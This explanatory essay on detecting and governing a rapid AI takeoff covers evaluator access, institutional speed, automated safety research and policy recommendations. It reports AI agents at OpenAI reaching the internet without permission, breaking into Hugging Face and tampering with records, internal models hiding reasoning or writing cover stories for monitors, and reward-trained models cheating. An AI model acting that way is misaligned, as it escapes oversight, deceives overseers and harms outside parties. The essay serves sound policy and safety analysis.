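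Keeping the strongest models in-house would protect the public from misuse, but it would also remove the main way outsiders follow progress. Anyone who judges Anthropic by its public models is already nearly three months behind. If the company stopped releasing new ones, that lag would grow by a month every month. Outsiders would have to rely on occasional results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician obtained with an unreleased version of Claude. Such a proof shows a model is very capable, but it is little evidence of how fast the company's research is moving.

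Accidents can also reveal what AI a company has. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving roughly 1,200 internal agents that it had given hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The public might never hear of a similar incident if it stayed within the developer's network and had no outside victim. Chan and colleagues found that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which measurements to report.

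Public tests become less informative as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). A model that can do 20-hour tasks and one that can do 200-hour tasks would both pass nearly everything on such a test, which would hide a tenfold difference. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes the same problem at Anthropic, whose best task-based tests of automated research no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

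According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. Measuring this directly by timing five experts on a single 200-hour task would take 1,000 hours of skilled work. Naam found that benchmark scores overstate what AI does in real work, so outsiders could also see a takeoff that isn't happening.

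Some models may also mislead the people testing them. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story to satisfy human monitors. An evaluator who trusted what these models wrote could underestimate both what they can do and how dangerous they are.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can study its private data without waiting for a release, but how much they learn depends on their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on the company's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it didn't. METR's broader assessment, published two weeks later, also drew on internal data and interviews.

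Outside reviewers can find faults in a company's reasoning even when they agree with its conclusion. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had, for example, overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating all of it. By November, METR had concluded that something like this acceleration was happening.

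Evaluators can also catch failures that a company misses. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The company took eleven months to notice. An inspector assigned to check that safeguards were running might have found the gap much sooner.

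Even good access doesn't guarantee a quick warning. Anthropic's models of 15 July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but METR published that finding only on 5 November, 16 weeks later. That delay would take up nearly a third of a one-year takeoff. In the week METR published, Anthropic was still saying it might soon meet its separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably met it already.

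Outside evaluators make it much more likely that someone independent will notice a takeoff. Whether the public and governments will find out in time is less certain. So far, evaluators have worked inside AI companies only because the companies invited them, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Institutions that move at human speed

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks readers to imagine the scientific and political changes of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. At that pace, the Second World War would last about seven months, the Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite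 different and much riskier.

AI would speed up technology much more than it would speed up human thought, and many institutions have fixed schedules, so the result would not be the same history happening faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining instead that technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and would be under more pressure to act on it.

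Past laws and treaties show how long a response can take.

| Rule | Start | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of September 2001 | October 2001 | 6 weeks |
| EU AI Act | Formal proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | January 1989 | 3 years 8 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | First talks, October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years |

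Only the first of these rules would have come into force before a one-year takeoff ended. A year after the EU proposed its AI Act, neither the European Parliament nor the member states had agreed on a position. Even at AI's ordinary pace of progress, the proposal was out of date before it became law. It contained no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months after the proposal, so legislators added them during the negotiations. Those rules took effect only in August 2025.

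Governments can act much faster after a shock, especially if they have already done some of the work. Many provisions of the PATRIOT Act existed as proposals before the September 11 attacks. Congress had little time to examine the law, though, and spent years revising the surveillance powers it granted. The final negotiations on the 1963 nuclear test ban took less than two weeks, but they followed almost five years of talks. The negotiators also left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect without on-site inspections. A treaty on compute would need inspectors, so countries could finish it that quickly only if they had already agreed on how inspections would work.

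People also have to respond faster to some dangers than to others. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up both attack and defence in cybersecurity, so defenders might keep pace. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Physical limits can also slow threats and give people more time, since new weapons need experiments and specialised materials. People would also have more time if AI became superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman at everything, which could happen.

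### Whether AI can speed up the response

AI might help people keep up by doing safety research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten common faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' methods significantly reduced all ten, and the best of them beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

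In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used this kind of training on an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model came close to the released model's scores on the same ten faults with about 2,400 training examples. Published methods for open models use hundreds or thousands of times more data. This suggests AI could make a lot of safety work cheap and quick. But the agents needed a measure of each fault before they could reduce it, and a model that hides its reasoning may have faults nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also caution that their finding doesn't directly apply to a model's overall alignment.

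AI does worse when there is no clear score to improve, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's November update included tasks that call for this kind of judgement. Models did worse than people at one of them, rating philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America reports that in another task, models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. If AI can't yet design good tests, people will have to keep inventing replacements for the saturated ones to tell whether a takeoff is under way.

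If AI does four fifths of a safety project ten times as fast, but people do the rest at their usual speed, the project finishes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than five times as fast. If capabilities were advancing ten times as fast, safety research would fall further behind every month. Capability research needs judgement too, but it has better measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text.

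AI could also help governments directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building tools now for forecasting, negotiating and advising on decisions, and removing rules that needlessly stop officials from using them. Good advice would help a leader who had only 20 minutes to decide, though the leader would still have to judge whether to trust it. Reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat for a higher score, so officials would need to be able to check the advice faster than they could do the analysis themselves.

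### The case for a slower takeoff

Most people who worry about takeoff would prefer a slow one, because developers could study the faults of weaker systems before building stronger ones and use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Regulators, who usually respond to problems they have seen, would have more evidence to act on, and rivals would have longer to negotiate. These advantages are greatest if strong AI fails in roughly the same ways as weak AI. They would help little against Yudkowsky's hypothetical AI, which behaves well until it can hide everything it does.

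In the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly. The argument was that an early takeoff was more likely to be slow because there were fewer chips in 2023 than there would be later, so companies would have less unused computing power with which to speed up suddenly. Supporters added that coordination was easier while only a handful of Western companies led the field. A month during takeoff is also more useful than a month before it, so losing a year before takeoff could be worthwhile if it made the takeoff six months longer.

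One objection at the time was that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Rapid development might then use up the years before takeoff and gain nothing. The conditions the argument assumed have also largely disappeared since 2023. Chinese companies are now only months behind, and a takeoff in 2027 would begin with an enormous supply of chips. The argument was right that seeing capable AI would change people's minds. By late 2026, many employees of AI companies and Altman himself had backed efforts to pace development.

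### Why slower might not be safer

A gradual takeoff may have no obvious point for a safety review, unlike the first atomic test or CERN's particle collider. Before the test, physicists calculated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN had experts assess whether the collider could destroy the Earth. In a slow takeoff, a company might release 20 slightly better models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who accepted any model with a risk below 2% would approve them all, although together they carry an 18% risk. Each harmless release could also make the next warning seem more alarmist.

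A slower takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up, which makes an accident more likely. If five companies reach a dangerous stage and each independently has a 90% chance of handling it safely, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. But having several developers at a similar level also makes it harder for anyone to seize power. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between companies, governments and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink the rest.

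People would also have longer to become dependent on AI. Few people check a calculator's arithmetic, because it is much less likely to be wrong than they are, so they would rarely notice if its answers were occasionally slightly off. Advice from AI could become just as hard to question. Societies have given up technologies before, but usually when the harm was visible or they had little to lose. They gave up the pesticide DDT after it had nearly wiped out several bird species, and airships when aeroplanes were already replacing them. An economy that had relied on AI for ten years would have much more to lose by giving it up than one that had used it for one.

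These objections weaken the case for a slow takeoff but don't reverse it. People might waste five years, but they could also use them to write rules, test safeguards and change course after mistakes. In a takeoff of a few months, they could do little that they hadn't prepared beforehand. Setting a limit on total risk in advance, instead of judging each model separately, would partly address the danger of small steps.

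### What governments should have ready

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, led by the research organisation GovAI, gives the most detailed recent advice on preparing for an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include researchers from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments have to prepare responses in advance and put them into effect as evidence appears. They want governments to learn what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to slow or redirect it, and help society cope with the effects.

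The table lists some of their main recommendations and adds a reason for starting each one early.

| Preparation | Use during a takeoff | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on how much research AI does and how fast models improve | Show when the pace changes | A change is visible only against earlier figures |
| Auditors inside AI companies | Check the reports and test models before the company uses them internally | Auditors need legal access, training and time to learn the systems |
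| A way to pause particular research jobs | Slow automated research without stopping every other use of AI | Data centres have to be able to tell the jobs apart |
| Isolated networks for automated research | Make it harder for AI to escape or for thieves to steal models | Companies have to rebuild their systems |
| Tools for verifying agreements | Let rivals slow down together | Governments won't trust equipment that nobody has tested |
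| Emergency plans and war games | Let officials act within days | Officials have to practise |

The auditors would resemble the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might require companies to have such auditors, which would give evaluators a right to enter without an invitation. They consider strong requirements most justified for companies whose AI leads in research ability or passes some threshold for it.

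They also suggest a speed limit on capabilities growth. This would directly address the fear that institutions can't keep up, but a government can enforce the limit only if it can measure how fast capabilities are growing. Saturated tests and models that behave differently under observation make that hard. A limit on compute is easier to check, though it controls progress less directly.

To help society adapt, Chan and colleagues recommend ensuring that AI used by governments follows the law, giving citizens access to AI that can help them detect and challenge abuses, and funding medical defences against engineered diseases. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share reports of AI incidents and make clear in advance how they would respond if a rival began to automate AI research on a large scale.

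Some of these powers are dangerous in themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except a favoured one. The reports and war games would cost fairly little if no takeoff came, but a power to halt research could do real harm if misused. Governments could reduce that danger by deciding now who may use the power, on what evidence, and which court can overrule them. They would have little time to work this out during an emergency.

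MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that well-aligned superintelligence will eventually help with many of these problems, but some of the problems would arrive before it, and some solutions work only if people start early. One of their examples is an agreement to share power after AGI. Before takeoff, no company or country can be sure of winning, so each has some reason to accept limits on whoever wins. Once one of them is far ahead, it has much less reason to agree.
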